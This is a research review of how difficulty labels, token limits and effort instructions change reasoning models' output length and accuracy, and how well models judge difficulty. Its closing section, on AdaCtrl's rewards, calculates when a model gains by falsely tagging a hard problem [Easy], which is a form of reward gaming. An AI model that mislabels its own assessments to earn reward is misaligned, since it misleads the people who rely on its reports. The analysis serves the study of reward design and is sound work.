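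If a model treats the label as a request, its reasoning length should shift on every problem, whether or not the label is true. A model can learn from ordinary training data to treat a statement of fact as a request. The Decision Transformer (2021), for example, learns to act from recordings of past behaviour. Each step in a recording contains a situation, an action, and the return, which is the total reward from that step to the end. The model learns to predict the action from the situation and the return.

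In the recordings, the return describes what happened later. When someone uses the model, the outcome isn't known yet, so they enter the return they want, and the model produces the kind of action that went with that return in the recordings. In one demonstration, the recordings were random walks through a network of nodes, with one point lost for each step before reaching the goal. Given the highest possible return, the model found shortest paths, even though it had learned only from random walks.

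A language model learns from text in which "this is a tricky one" often comes before a long solution, so a user who writes that phrase may get a long solution even if the problem is easy. The link between the phrase and the solution's length is probably weaker than the link between recorded returns and outcomes in the Decision Transformer, where the returns are always correct because they are calculated from the actual outcome. People's remarks about difficulty are often wrong, and they describe the problem rather than the length of the solution.

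A description in a prompt can sometimes affect a language model's output the way a request would. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also compared prompts that ended by telling the model it was a "world-class" essayist, translator and so on with prompts that said "skilled" instead. Judges preferred the "world-class" output 61.2% of the time overall, ranging from 54.4% for translation to 74.4% for essays. The phrase changed the output even though it contains no instruction and no information about the task.

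The two readings differ most clearly on an easy problem labelled "hard". The label should have little effect if the model treats it as information, but should lengthen the reasoning if the model treats it as a request. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) comes close to this case, though its questions imply difficulty instead of stating it. It uses trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. One resembles the birthday paradox, which is about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are (one). OpenAI's o3 tried complex solutions and did poorly when it could recognise the paradox, and it did better when extra irrelevant details hid the resemblance.

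So a model can treat an easy question as hard because it looks hard. But a famous paradox is also associated with a particular method, and o3 may have been following that method rather than reacting to the apparent difficulty.

### A reminder to be quick on easy problems

In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a conditional instruction added to the prompt: "Please think quickly if you find it easy. Otherwise, take your time." The table shows how the instruction changed the average number of output tokens and, in percentage points, accuracy. For Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, they used 60 problems.

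| Test set | 7B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 14B: tokens | 14B: accuracy | 32B: tokens | 32B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14.3% | −0.9 | +3.9% | +0.3 | −7.6% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | −4.6% | +0.8 | −0.3% | 0.0 | −6.8% | −0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | −3.4% | −3.3 | +5.1% | 0.0 | −1.7% | −3.3 |
| Omni-MATH | −5.9% | 0.0 | −7.1% | −5.0 | −7.3% | −1.7 |
| GPQA | −4.3% | −2.5 | +2.6% | −1.0 | −11.6% | −2.5 |

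If the reminder worked as intended, it would cut tokens sharply on GSM8K and hardly at all on the AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model came closest to this pattern, cutting its tokens from 1,057 to 906 on GSM8K and much less elsewhere. The 14-billion model wrote slightly more on GSM8K, but it started at only 584 tokens there, so it had less to cut. The 32-billion model made its largest cut on GPQA, which is not an easy set, and lost accuracy there.

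Even the best of these cuts is small compared with what was possible. When Liu and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model answer without a reasoning trace, its GSM8K responses averaged 243 tokens and its accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 88.5%.

Many of the smaller differences are probably noise, since each model answered each question once. Each 3.3-point loss on the AIME is one problem, and the 14-billion-parameter model's 5-point loss on Omni-MATH is three problems. A single response can also shift the average length. If one AIME response runs to the limit of 16,384 tokens instead of stopping at 2,000, the average over 30 problems rises by about 480 tokens, nearly all of the 14-billion-parameter model's increase.

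An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse of the intended pattern. With the reminder, its output stayed about the same length on GSM8K (261 tokens, compared with 260 without it) but became 15% shorter on MATH-500 and 20% shorter on the AIME. However, the model solved only one of the 30 AIME problems without the reminder, while Guo and colleagues had measured about 50% accuracy for the same model. Its responses were also very short, so it probably wasn't reasoning in its usual way.

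Liu and colleagues argue that a reminder of this kind needs a model that can both judge difficulty and follow the instruction, and they doubt that these models do either reliably. *Learning When to Think* (2025) shows that a prompt can make a model reason less often without making it choose the right problems to reason about. A prompt with an ellipsis made a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 skip its reasoning on some problems. But when the researchers sorted the MATH-500 problems into eight levels by the model's pass rate over 16 attempts, the model skipped its reasoning on about the same share of problems at every level, and other wordings of the prompt didn't help.

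### A sentence at the start of the reply

Liu and colleagues then tried supplying the judgement themselves by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Replies to easy problems began with "This is a simple question, let's think quickly," and replies to hard ones with "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly." They also swapped the openings for some easy and some hard problems.

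These openings cut token use far more than the reminder did, especially when the stated difficulty matched the problem. This makes sense for easy problems, where the matching opening calls for speed, but is harder to explain for hard ones, where it calls for thoroughness and should, if anything, lengthen the reasoning.

A sentence in the reply has an advantage over the same sentence in the prompt. Models learn from many documents that continue the way they began, so a long, hesitant trace is unlikely after "let's think quickly". The sentence also specifies the difficulty, which the reminder left open.

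Because of this, comparing the reminder with the opening doesn't isolate the effect of position. The two also differ in who judges the difficulty, and only the reminder's instruction is conditional. The opening also combines a statement about difficulty with an instruction about effort. "Let's think quickly" might have produced the whole effect, with "this is a simple question" adding nothing. Liu and colleagues describe no test of the two phrases separately, and none with a neutral sentence in the same place. The neutral sentence would matter because any words inserted where a distilled model normally starts its trace might disturb its habit of writing a long one.

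If the openings were pure requests, "let's think quickly" should shorten responses as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The advantage of matched openings over swapped ones suggests that the problem itself still influenced the model. Liu and colleagues then trained models to write such a sentence themselves.

### A "hard" hint during training

In *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) stated the problem's difficulty in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which answers questions about images, mostly on geometry and school mathematics problems with diagrams.

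People tend to recheck a suspiciously quick solution to a problem they know is hard, and the researchers wanted the model to do the same. They also wanted it to explore hard problems more thoroughly before committing to an answer.

The model first trained on 2,074 problems of mostly moderate difficulty, then on 614 problems that it had solved in about 8% to 25% of earlier attempts. Each of the 614 problems came with a hint that began "Current sample belongs to HARD level reasoning dataset" and gave a pass-rate range from the earlier attempts. It included a warning that the figures might change during training and ended with the instruction "USE as adaptive reference for the thought-depth calibration and reflective checks."

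The researchers ran the second stage with and without the hint under five versions of GRPO. Some versions gave extra weight to problems on which few attempts succeeded, and some left out the division by the group's standard deviation. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets, four of mathematics with images and one of visual perception:

| Version of GRPO | Without hint | With hint | Difference |
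|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | 59.4% | 59.2% | −0.2 |
| Standard scores, exponential weights | 59.4% | 59.9% | +0.5 |
| No division, exponential weights | 60.0% | 59.7% | −0.3 |
| No division, linear weights | 59.0% | 59.3% | +0.3 |
| No division, inverse weights | 59.9% | 59.7% | −0.2 |

The differences in the five main comparisons average almost exactly zero, though on single test sets the hint's effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.7. Two further versions gained 0.6 and 0.4 points with the hint, which brings the average over all seven to a little under 0.2.

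Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint gave no consistent improvement, but credit it with helping to reach their best score, 31.7%, on MathVision, a difficult set of competition problems. Their run with standard scores and no hint also reached 31.7%, and adding the hint to that run lowered the result to 30.3%.

The hint did change how the model reasoned. Its reasoning traces grew longer during training, its output became more varied, and it moved further from the model it started as. More reasoning without more accuracy is not so surprising after the work of He and colleagues, who found that length made little difference on questions with a pass rate below 25%, and all the problems in this second stage were at or below that level. (He and colleagues studied text-only models, so the comparison is loose.)

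We also can't tell from the experiment whether the model used the hint as information. Every problem in the second stage was labelled "HARD", so the label could not help the model distinguish one training problem from another. Reinforcement learning could only teach the model to associate the hint with whatever behaviour earned rewards on these problems. The hint also includes an instruction to adjust the depth of thought and check the work, which could have lengthened the reasoning without any mention of difficulty.

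### Token limits compared at equal lengths

A token limit appears to leave less room for interpretation because it contains a number. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested whether models act on that number. The main experiment used Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects and has up to ten options per question.

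The prompt gave the model a maximum number of tokens for its reasoning, told it to choose a suitable strategy, and told it to answer once it had enough evidence. The researchers did not enforce the limit while the model was reasoning. Reasoning length fell by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made almost no difference:

| Limit in the prompt | GPQA: median length | GPQA: traces within limit | MMLU-Pro: median length | MMLU-Pro: traces within limit |
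|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,487 | – | 1,094 | – |
| 512 | 3,741 | 1.9% | 885 | 23.6% |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | 29.6% | 881 | 77.5% |
| 8,192 | 3,699 | 90.6% | 929 | 96.4% |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | 99.2% | 905 | 99.6% |

On GPQA, a limit of 16,384 tokens shortened the model's reasoning nearly as much as a limit of 512, even though the model usually needs far fewer than 16,384 tokens and almost always exceeded the 512 limit. It seems to have responded to any limit as if it were a general request to be brief.

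A simple classifier could identify which of the four limits the prompt contained from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, with about 94% accuracy on GPQA and 91% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning began, the classifier's accuracy mostly fell to chance. The pass-rate range in Chen, Liu and colleagues' hint may have had as little influence as these limits, though nobody has checked.

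Carlon and colleagues also tested whether the shorter reasoning was better. If a prompt cuts a trace from 1,000 tokens to 700 with no loss of accuracy, the model may have reached its answer sooner, or it may have reached it at the same point and done less checking afterwards. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers generated one response with the limit in the prompt and one without, stopped both after the same number of tokens, and took the option to which the model then assigned the highest probability. If a response had already finished, they kept its answer.

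At equal lengths, the limit had little effect on accuracy. On GPQA the change was between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on where the reasoning was cut off, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. On MMLU-Pro the only clear gain was 2.0 points, when both responses were cut off at 512 tokens.

A larger experiment compared eight added sentences or short instructions with an unchanged prompt. The model answered each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions eight times under each wording:

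| Added to the prompt | Median reasoning length | Accuracy when stopped at 512 tokens | Accuracy when stopped at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,083 | 59.7% | 72.1% |
| An irrelevant number | 1,020 | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Limit of 512, no advice | 924 | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| Limit of 2,048, with advice | 921 | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Limit of 512, with advice | 900 | 60.1% | 72.0% |
| Notice of a stop at exactly 2,048 | 900 | 60.7% | 72.3% |
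| Notice of a stop at exactly 512 | 857 | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| A limited budget, no number | 874 | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| Advice to be very concise | 679 | 63.5% | 73.1% |

Describing the budget as "limited" without giving a number shortened the reasoning slightly more than most of the numeric budgets did. The largest effect came from an effort instruction that mentions neither difficulty nor tokens: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." This instruction cut the median reasoning length by 37% and raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points.

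Part of that gain came from responses finishing earlier. With the concise instruction, 36.4% of responses had finished by 512 tokens, compared with 20.3% without it. Where neither response had finished, the instruction still gave a 2.7-point advantage, so the unfinished reasoning was also somewhat better. At 2,048 tokens the overall advantage had shrunk to 1.0 point, which could be chance.

Words in a prompt can have a much stronger effect if the model has been trained to respond to them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, each of which is a short line of text placed before the user's message, such as "Reasoning: low". When Carlon and colleagues stopped these models at 512 tokens, low and medium effort scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher than high effort, mostly because more of their responses had finished. High effort could still be more accurate when it had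 enough tokens to finish.

### Testing a difficulty label by itself

None of these experiments varies only a statement of difficulty in an ordinary prompt. Liu and colleagues' openings include an instruction and are placed in the model's reply. Chen, Liu and colleagues' hint was part of a training run, and Carlon and colleagues' prompts don't mention difficulty. No published study seems to have compared "this problem is easy", "this problem is hard" and no label on the same problems, with everything else unchanged. So there is little evidence on how a difficulty label alone affects a model without special training, although the experiment would need few resources.

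An experiment on difficulty labels would need a neutral sentence as a control, because adding almost any text can change reasoning length. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text may be enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and that much longer prompts shortened it by half. A difficulty label is only a few tokens long, so its effect as extra text should be smaller, though it may not be zero. In Carlon and colleagues' experiment, a sentence with an irrelevant number, which the model was free to ignore, was associated with a median reasoning length about 6% shorter. If "this problem is easy" shortened reasoning by 6%, that alone would not show that the model was responding to the stated difficulty.

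The problems would also have to cover a wide range of pass rates. If the label "hard" works as information, it should affect problems whose difficulty is unclear at first sight the most, and two plus three very little. If it works as a request, it should lengthen the reasoning on both. A single average over all the problems would hide this difference. *Reasoning Shift* gives another reason to separate the results by difficulty. In 50 attempts at each of 30 olympiad-style problems, long irrelevant text reduced accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

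Varying the stated source of a difficulty label would test more directly whether a model treats the label as information. The prompt could attribute the same label to an examination board in one version and to a random number generator in another. A model that uses the label as information should ignore the random one, while a model that treats the word "hard" as a request for more reasoning should reason for longer in both versions.

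Such a test would need many responses, since a model's answers to the same question can vary in length by thousands of tokens. Carlon and colleagues collected 4,000 responses for each wording, and their estimates of the effect on accuracy at 512 tokens still had a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. An effect as small as the average one Chen, Liu and colleagues found would be too small to detect with that margin of error.

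## How well models judge difficulty for themselves

A prompt such as "be quick if the problem is easy" leaves the model to decide which problems are easy. Liu and colleagues doubted that their models could do this reliably. Later studies have found mixed results, partly because they define judgement differently and check it against different facts.

### Three kinds of self-estimate

Researchers obtain a model's own estimate of difficulty in three ways. They can ask the model to rate the problem, for example from 1 to 10. They can infer the estimate from the length of its reasoning, assuming that a model writes more when it judges a problem to be harder. Or they can train a small program to predict difficulty from the numbers the network computes as it reads the question.

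A model's estimate of a problem's difficulty can be checked against the model's own pass rate, human difficulty ratings, or the length of reasoning the model needs. The last is the most useful for deciding how long to reason, but it is hard to measure, so most studies use pass rates or human ratings.

These can differ widely. If the small model in the earlier clerk example rated that question 2 out of 10, the rating would match the teacher's view and the short reasoning needed, but it would badly overestimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

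A model's difficulty ratings can also predict its failures without any self-knowledge. Most models do worse at competition mathematics than at history, so a model that rates all mathematics as hard will seem well informed. Ratings are better evidence of self-knowledge if they distinguish harder from easier problems of the same kind, or if a weak model rates a problem as harder than a strong model does.

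### Rating economics problems without solving them

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models the same 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single checkable answer. Every problem had a clean version and a version with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. The models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

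In separate conversations, each model rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10, with an instruction not to solve it. The clean problems got an average rating of 5.88 with a standard deviation of 2.12, so the models did not simply call everything easy. But the correlation between a model's rating of a problem and its accuracy on it was only −0.185, where −1 would be a perfect match between higher ratings and lower accuracy. The table sorts the ratings into four groups of roughly equal size:

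| Model's own rating | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, red herring | Loss in points | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Models could pick out the problems they were most likely to fail. Among problems they rated as easier, the ratings did little to predict accuracy, which was no higher on problems rated 4 or less than on those rated around 5 or 6.

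The weak correlation may slightly understate how well each model judges difficulty, because it pools models whose accuracy on the clean problems ranged from 27% to 83% and which may use the scale differently. However, if the ratings reflected each model's own ability, weaker models should give higher ratings. There was almost no sign of this, as the rank correlation between a model's average rating and its accuracy was −0.07. The ratings seem to describe how hard the problems look in general, rather than how hard they are for the model giving the rating.

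The red herring reduced accuracy most on problems that the models rated easy. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that never solves a problem has no correct answers to lose, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest-rated group as in the easiest. Over all the cases, the loss shrank by 1.8 percentage points for each extra point of rated difficulty. When Akimitsu dropped the cases in which a model solved the clean problem less than half the time, the loss shrank by only 0.9 points per rating point. The contrast is also milder in relative terms, since the models lost about 26% of their correct answers in the easiest-rated group and 16% in the hardest.

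The difficulty ratings did not reflect the damage. On average, models rated the red-herring versions 0.18 points easier than the clean ones. A difference that small could be chance, but the ratings should have gone up if the models had identified the passage as an obstacle.

The same experiment gives little support for having models reason longer on problems they call easy. The red herring lowered scores by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for models with no reasoning mode, a difference that could be due to chance.

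### Ratings given with or after an answer

Difficulty ratings look better in two studies that cover many subjects and collect the rating once the model has an answer. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams. Each reply had to include an answer and scores from 0 to 10 for confidence and perceived difficulty. Confidence fell as perceived difficulty rose. Accuracy was above 90% in the most confident replies and fell steadily as confidence dropped.

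The correlation is between the difficulty and uncertainty that the model reported in the same reply. A model that has just written a low confidence score may add a high difficulty score to be consistent, whether or not either score is right. Godoy reports a positive correlation without giving its size, and connects perceived difficulty to accuracy only through uncertainty.

The exam questions also differ in ways that are easy to recognise. Average accuracy was 93.9% in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics, and it was 86.2% on the national school-leaving exam and 61.4% on the entrance exam of a military engineering institute. A model could therefore predict many of its errors from the subject alone, but it could not do this for a set of 60 problems that all come from graduate microeconomics.

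In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared models' self-ratings directly with their success. They gave 12 models 38 tasks, ranging from coding and chess puzzles to translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, its ability at the task and the effort the task took. None of the scales covered difficulty itself, but effort comes close.

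Each scale's score is in effect how often a randomly chosen wrong answer has a worse rating than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On a selection of the tasks, the scores were strong for ratings that consist of a single number. Effort ratings scored 0.89 for a Qwen model and 0.83 for a Llama model, and ability ratings scored 0.89 for both GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

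On the full set of tasks, the best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points out of 100. This comparison somewhat favours the new scales, because the researchers chose the best one for each model after seeing the results. Effort also did well in other analyses and was usually the best predictor on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Confidence and ability did better on tasks that mostly need recall. This makes sense, since people can also fail to remember a fact without feeling that they worked hard.

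There is also some evidence here that the ratings depend on the model as well as the question. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. The ratings still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for response length and difficulty ratings from an outside source. The economics study lacked this kind of evidence, as strong and weak models gave similar ratings.

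The three studies are not really in conflict, because they test different things:

| Study | Problems | When the model gives its rating | What the rating is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu | 60 in one field | Without solving the problem | The model's accuracy on that problem |
| Godoy | 4,515 exam questions in many subjects | In the same reply as the answer | The model's stated uncertainty |
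| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 38 tasks of many kinds | After answering | Whether that answer was right |

The timing of the rating probably matters a great deal. A model that rates difficulty after answering can draw on its own working, including any false starts, rather than the question alone. But by then the rating is too late to set how long the model reasons about that question.

### Acting on a judgement made beforehand

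Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested judgements made before answering. They let six models decline questions from the harder half of their tasks. In some versions of the prompt, the model first had to reflect on its confidence, its ability or the effort the question would take. If a model declined questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would stay about the same, so a rise in accuracy means that it tended to leave out questions it would have got wrong. The table gives accuracy on the questions that each model chose to answer:

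| Model | Must answer | May decline | Reflects on effort first | Reflects on all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

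Claude and DeepSeek improved by 13 and 15 points when they reflected on all three, while Gemini, Qwen and Llama barely improved. The ratings that these models gave beforehand helped predict which questions they would fail, but the models mostly answered anyway. A model can therefore have a reasonable estimate of difficulty and not use it.

### Calling a question easy and writing more

Reasoning models often open a response with an unprompted comment on difficulty, such as "This looks like a simple problem". Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, checked whether responses that call a problem simple are also shorter. ("System 1" is a psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.) They wrote 422 questions in English and Chinese that should need almost no reasoning. Each of four small models that do not write reasoning traces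 had to answer a question correctly 30 times out of 30 for it to be included.

The questions were all easy by design. Counting the whole response, the 28 reasoning models wrote 13.8 times as many tokens on them as the four small models did. GPT-4o sorted the text before the first blank line of each response by what it said about the question's difficulty: easy, neutral, difficult or no comment. Qwen models tended to call the questions easy, while the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied more in their remarks.

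Zhang, Nie and colleagues found that in 18 of the 23 models they compared, responses that opened by calling the question easy were *longer* than the model's average response. In three models that they examined more closely, these responses also had higher entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. The researchers suggest that the models may doubt their first impression and explore further.

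A more mundane explanation is that the models make these remarks mostly on questions that get long responses anyway. The remarks were most frequent on reasoning questions, which averaged 714 tokens in English, and less frequent on analysis questions, which averaged 538. Comparing responses to the same question with and without the remark would show which explanation is right. Under either one, these models show little sign of shortening their responses after calling a question easy, and "This looks simple" may be little more than a habitual way to begin.

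### Reasoning length as a judgement

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* presents the model's longer reasoning traces on harder competition problems as evidence that it adapts its computation to difficulty. If reasoning length is an implied judgement of difficulty, the model seems at first to judge well.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, give a counterexample from the same model. They gave it a summing question, a squaring question, and a question that required it to sum and then square. Squaring alone should take less work than the combined task, but DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more reasoning tokens on the squaring question, and its accuracy was 12.5% lower. The researchers sampled several attempts at each question. If there were eight, as in their main tests, the difference in accuracy is a single attempt, so the example illustrates a possible fault but doesn't show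 how common it is.

For their larger experiments, the researchers define a problem's complexity as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution, and propose that an efficient model's average reasoning length should be proportional to it. Because nobody can compute that minimum for ordinary problems, they test two consequences that don't require knowing it. Problems that need more steps should take more tokens, and when a prompt asks two unrelated questions, the reasoning length should equal the sum of the lengths for each question alone.

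For the first test, they wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each with 30 versions that repeat an operation from one to 30 times. One question asks for the result of repeatedly updating a small table of numbers by fixed rules. The rank correlation between the number of repetitions and reasoning length was above 0.96 in nine of ten models. The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 0.88. On the language questions, its reasoning tended to get shorter as the number of repetitions rose (a correlation of −0.35).

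These correlations slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers averaged the lengths over all the questions before correlating them, which smooths out the exceptions. A model could also pass this test without judging difficulty, since each extra update adds its own text to the trace.

The second test used 250 pairs of MATH-500 questions from different subjects. The measure of failure was

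deviation = total of |combined length − sum of separate lengths| ÷ total of the sums of separate lengths

If a model needs 1,000 tokens for one question and 2,000 for another, it should need about 3,000 for both. A combined length of 2,000 or 4,000 would be off by a third, a deviation of 0.33. The ten models' typical deviations ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. Two of the ten had special training to control their reasoning length, and they did only slightly better than most, at 0.33 and 0.34.

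Some of this deviation is noise, because an average over eight attempts is only a rough estimate. Even a model whose true averages added up perfectly would show some deviation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't say how much to expect from noise alone.

Making lengths more consistent seemed to help. The researchers took correct traces from a larger model, chose those whose lengths came closest to adding up, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's deviation fell from 0.53 to 0.31, and its average accuracy on six test sets rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct traces from the same larger model raised accuracy only to 49.3%. However, the accuracy tests cut responses off at 10,240 tokens, and Zhang, Nie and colleagues report that this model averages 12,339 tokens on AIME 2024. If the chosen traces also taught the model to write less, part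 of the gain may have come from finishing more responses before the cutoff.

In other tasks, too, models do not always reason longer when the problem is harder. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model used slightly fewer tokens to draw two objects in one picture made of text characters than to draw a single object, although short animations took far more. In Akimitsu's economics problems, the red herring lowered the models' accuracy, but it did not raise their difficulty ratings and had no detectable effect on the number of reasoning tokens.

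### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain information about difficulty that is missing from its ratings and reasoning length. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for this information in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without a separate reasoning mode. They used DeepMath, a collection of mostly olympiad-style problems with human difficulty labels. After the model had read a question but before it wrote anything, they recorded the numbers its last layer had computed for the final token. They then trained a linear probe to predict the human label from a weighted sum of those numbers.

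The probe's average predictions were close to the labels, at 2.7 for problems labelled 3, 5.0 for those labelled 5 and 9.6 for those labelled 9. It also placed the grade-school problems of GSM8K towards the easy end, though it had not been trained on them.

Lee, Yin and colleagues traced part of the signal to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the last layer, four heads responded more to easy problems and four others more to hard ones, and changing the strength of these heads changed the probe's estimate. A probe also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only one of that model's heads stood out clearly. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the four heads that had responded more to easy problems showed the opposite pattern.

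Zhang, Nie and colleagues found a related signal in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a small classifier to distinguish their own simple questions from AIME problems, then applied it to MATH-500. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier labeled 27.9% of level 1 problems as difficult, and this share rose at every level, reaching 91.1% at level 5. The classifier may have partly learned to recognize competition mathematics, since its hard examples were all competition problems and its easy ones came from many subjects.

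Both studies checked their probes against human difficulty levels. Brown and colleagues instead trained their predictor, which also reads internal activations, on the model's own measured success. Its predictions tracked that success far more closely than the ratings in the economics study tracked accuracy, though the models and problems were different and the predictor had many measured results to learn from. This suggests that a model's activations can be used to predict its success better than the rating it gives when asked.

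## Training a model to label a problem before solving it

Models often estimate a problem's difficulty without adjusting their reasoning to match, and some label a question easy and then write more than usual about it. Training can teach a model to begin its response with a difficulty label and then reason at a length that fits the label. Because the label comes first, it can influence the rest of the response. The method works only if the label matches how hard the problem is for that model and also changes how long the model reasons.

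Asking a model to label a problem's difficulty can lower its accuracy if it hasn't been trained to use the label. In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two such Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to begin each answer by labelling the problem easy or hard. Accuracy fell for both models on all four test sets, and the larger model's score on GSM8K dropped from 93.9% to 85.8%. The researchers think the request acts as noise for a model that has not learned to connect a label with an amount of reasoning.

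### Eight thousand tagged examples

The AdaCtrl method teaches this connection in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on problems from DeepMath, which come with difficulty levels from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues counted levels up to 5 as easy and higher levels as hard. The Qwen model wrote its own short solutions to the easy problems, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote long reasoning traces for the hard ones. The researchers kept only correct solutions, put [Easy] in front of the short ones and [Hard] in front of the long ones, and trained on 4,000 of each.

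In these examples, every [Easy] solution is short and written by Qwen, and every [Hard] solution is long and written by DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore learn that [Hard] means "write like DeepSeek-R1" without learning which problems should get that tag.

After the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter model answered AIME 2024 problems correctly only 11% of the time, yet it labeled only 18% of its responses [Hard]. Huang and colleagues suggest that this stage mostly teaches the format of the tags, and that the model learns to judge difficulty in the second stage.

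### Three rewards

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on another 30,000 DeepMath problems. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns up to three rewards:

correctness = 1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong

tag = 1 if the tag matches the group's result, 0 if it doesn't, −1 if there is no tag

brevity = 1 − (1 − cos(π × length ÷ longest length in the group)) ÷ 2 if the tag is [Easy], 0 otherwise

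total = correctness + α × tag + β × brevity

In the main experiments, α and β are both 0.5. The group's result is "easy" if the pass rate is above 0.625 (at least 11 of 16 attempts correct) and "hard" otherwise. This replaces the data set's fixed difficulty level with a measure of the model's own performance, which changes as the model improves.

The brevity reward falls from nearly 1 for an attempt that is very short compared with the longest in its group to 0 for the longest itself. It is 0.85 for an attempt a quarter as long as the longest and 0.5 for one half as long. Length does not affect the reward for a [Hard] attempt.

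Suppose 11 of the 16 attempts are correct and the longest is 4,000 tokens. The table gives the total reward for four possible attempts, along with what they would have earned if one fewer attempt had been correct:

| Attempt | 11 correct (easy) | 10 correct (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, [Easy], 1,000 tokens | 1 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 1.93 | 1 + 0 + 0.43 = 1.43 |
| Right, [Hard], 3,000 tokens | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 | 1 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.50 |
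| Wrong, [Easy], 1,000 tokens | −1 + 0.50 + 0.43 = −0.07 | −1 + 0 + 0.43 = −0.57 |
| Wrong, [Hard], 3,000 tokens | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1.00 | −1 + 0.50 + 0 = −0.50 |

When 11 attempts are correct, the short [Easy] answer gets nearly twice the reward of the correct [Hard] one, but when 10 are correct, it gets slightly less than the [Hard] one. A single attempt can therefore change which tag counts as right, and if a problem's true pass rate is near the threshold, the result is close to random. Wrong answers also get the brevity reward, so a short wrong answer tagged [Easy] is penalized less than a long one with the same tag.

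### When a false [Easy] tag pays

The 10-correct column raises the question of whether a model could profit by calling hard problems easy. Huang and colleagues don't work this out, but it follows from their formulas. On a problem that the group finds hard, an honest [Hard] tag earns α, while a false [Easy] tag earns β times the brevity reward. Leaving correctness aside, the false tag pays when

brevity > α ÷ β

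With equal weights this never happens, because the brevity reward is always below 1. But honesty wins narrowly when the false answer is short:

| Length compared with the longest attempt | Brevity | Honest tag's lead, α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | Honest tag's lead, α = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| 25% | 0.85 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.15 | +0.43 | +0.35 |

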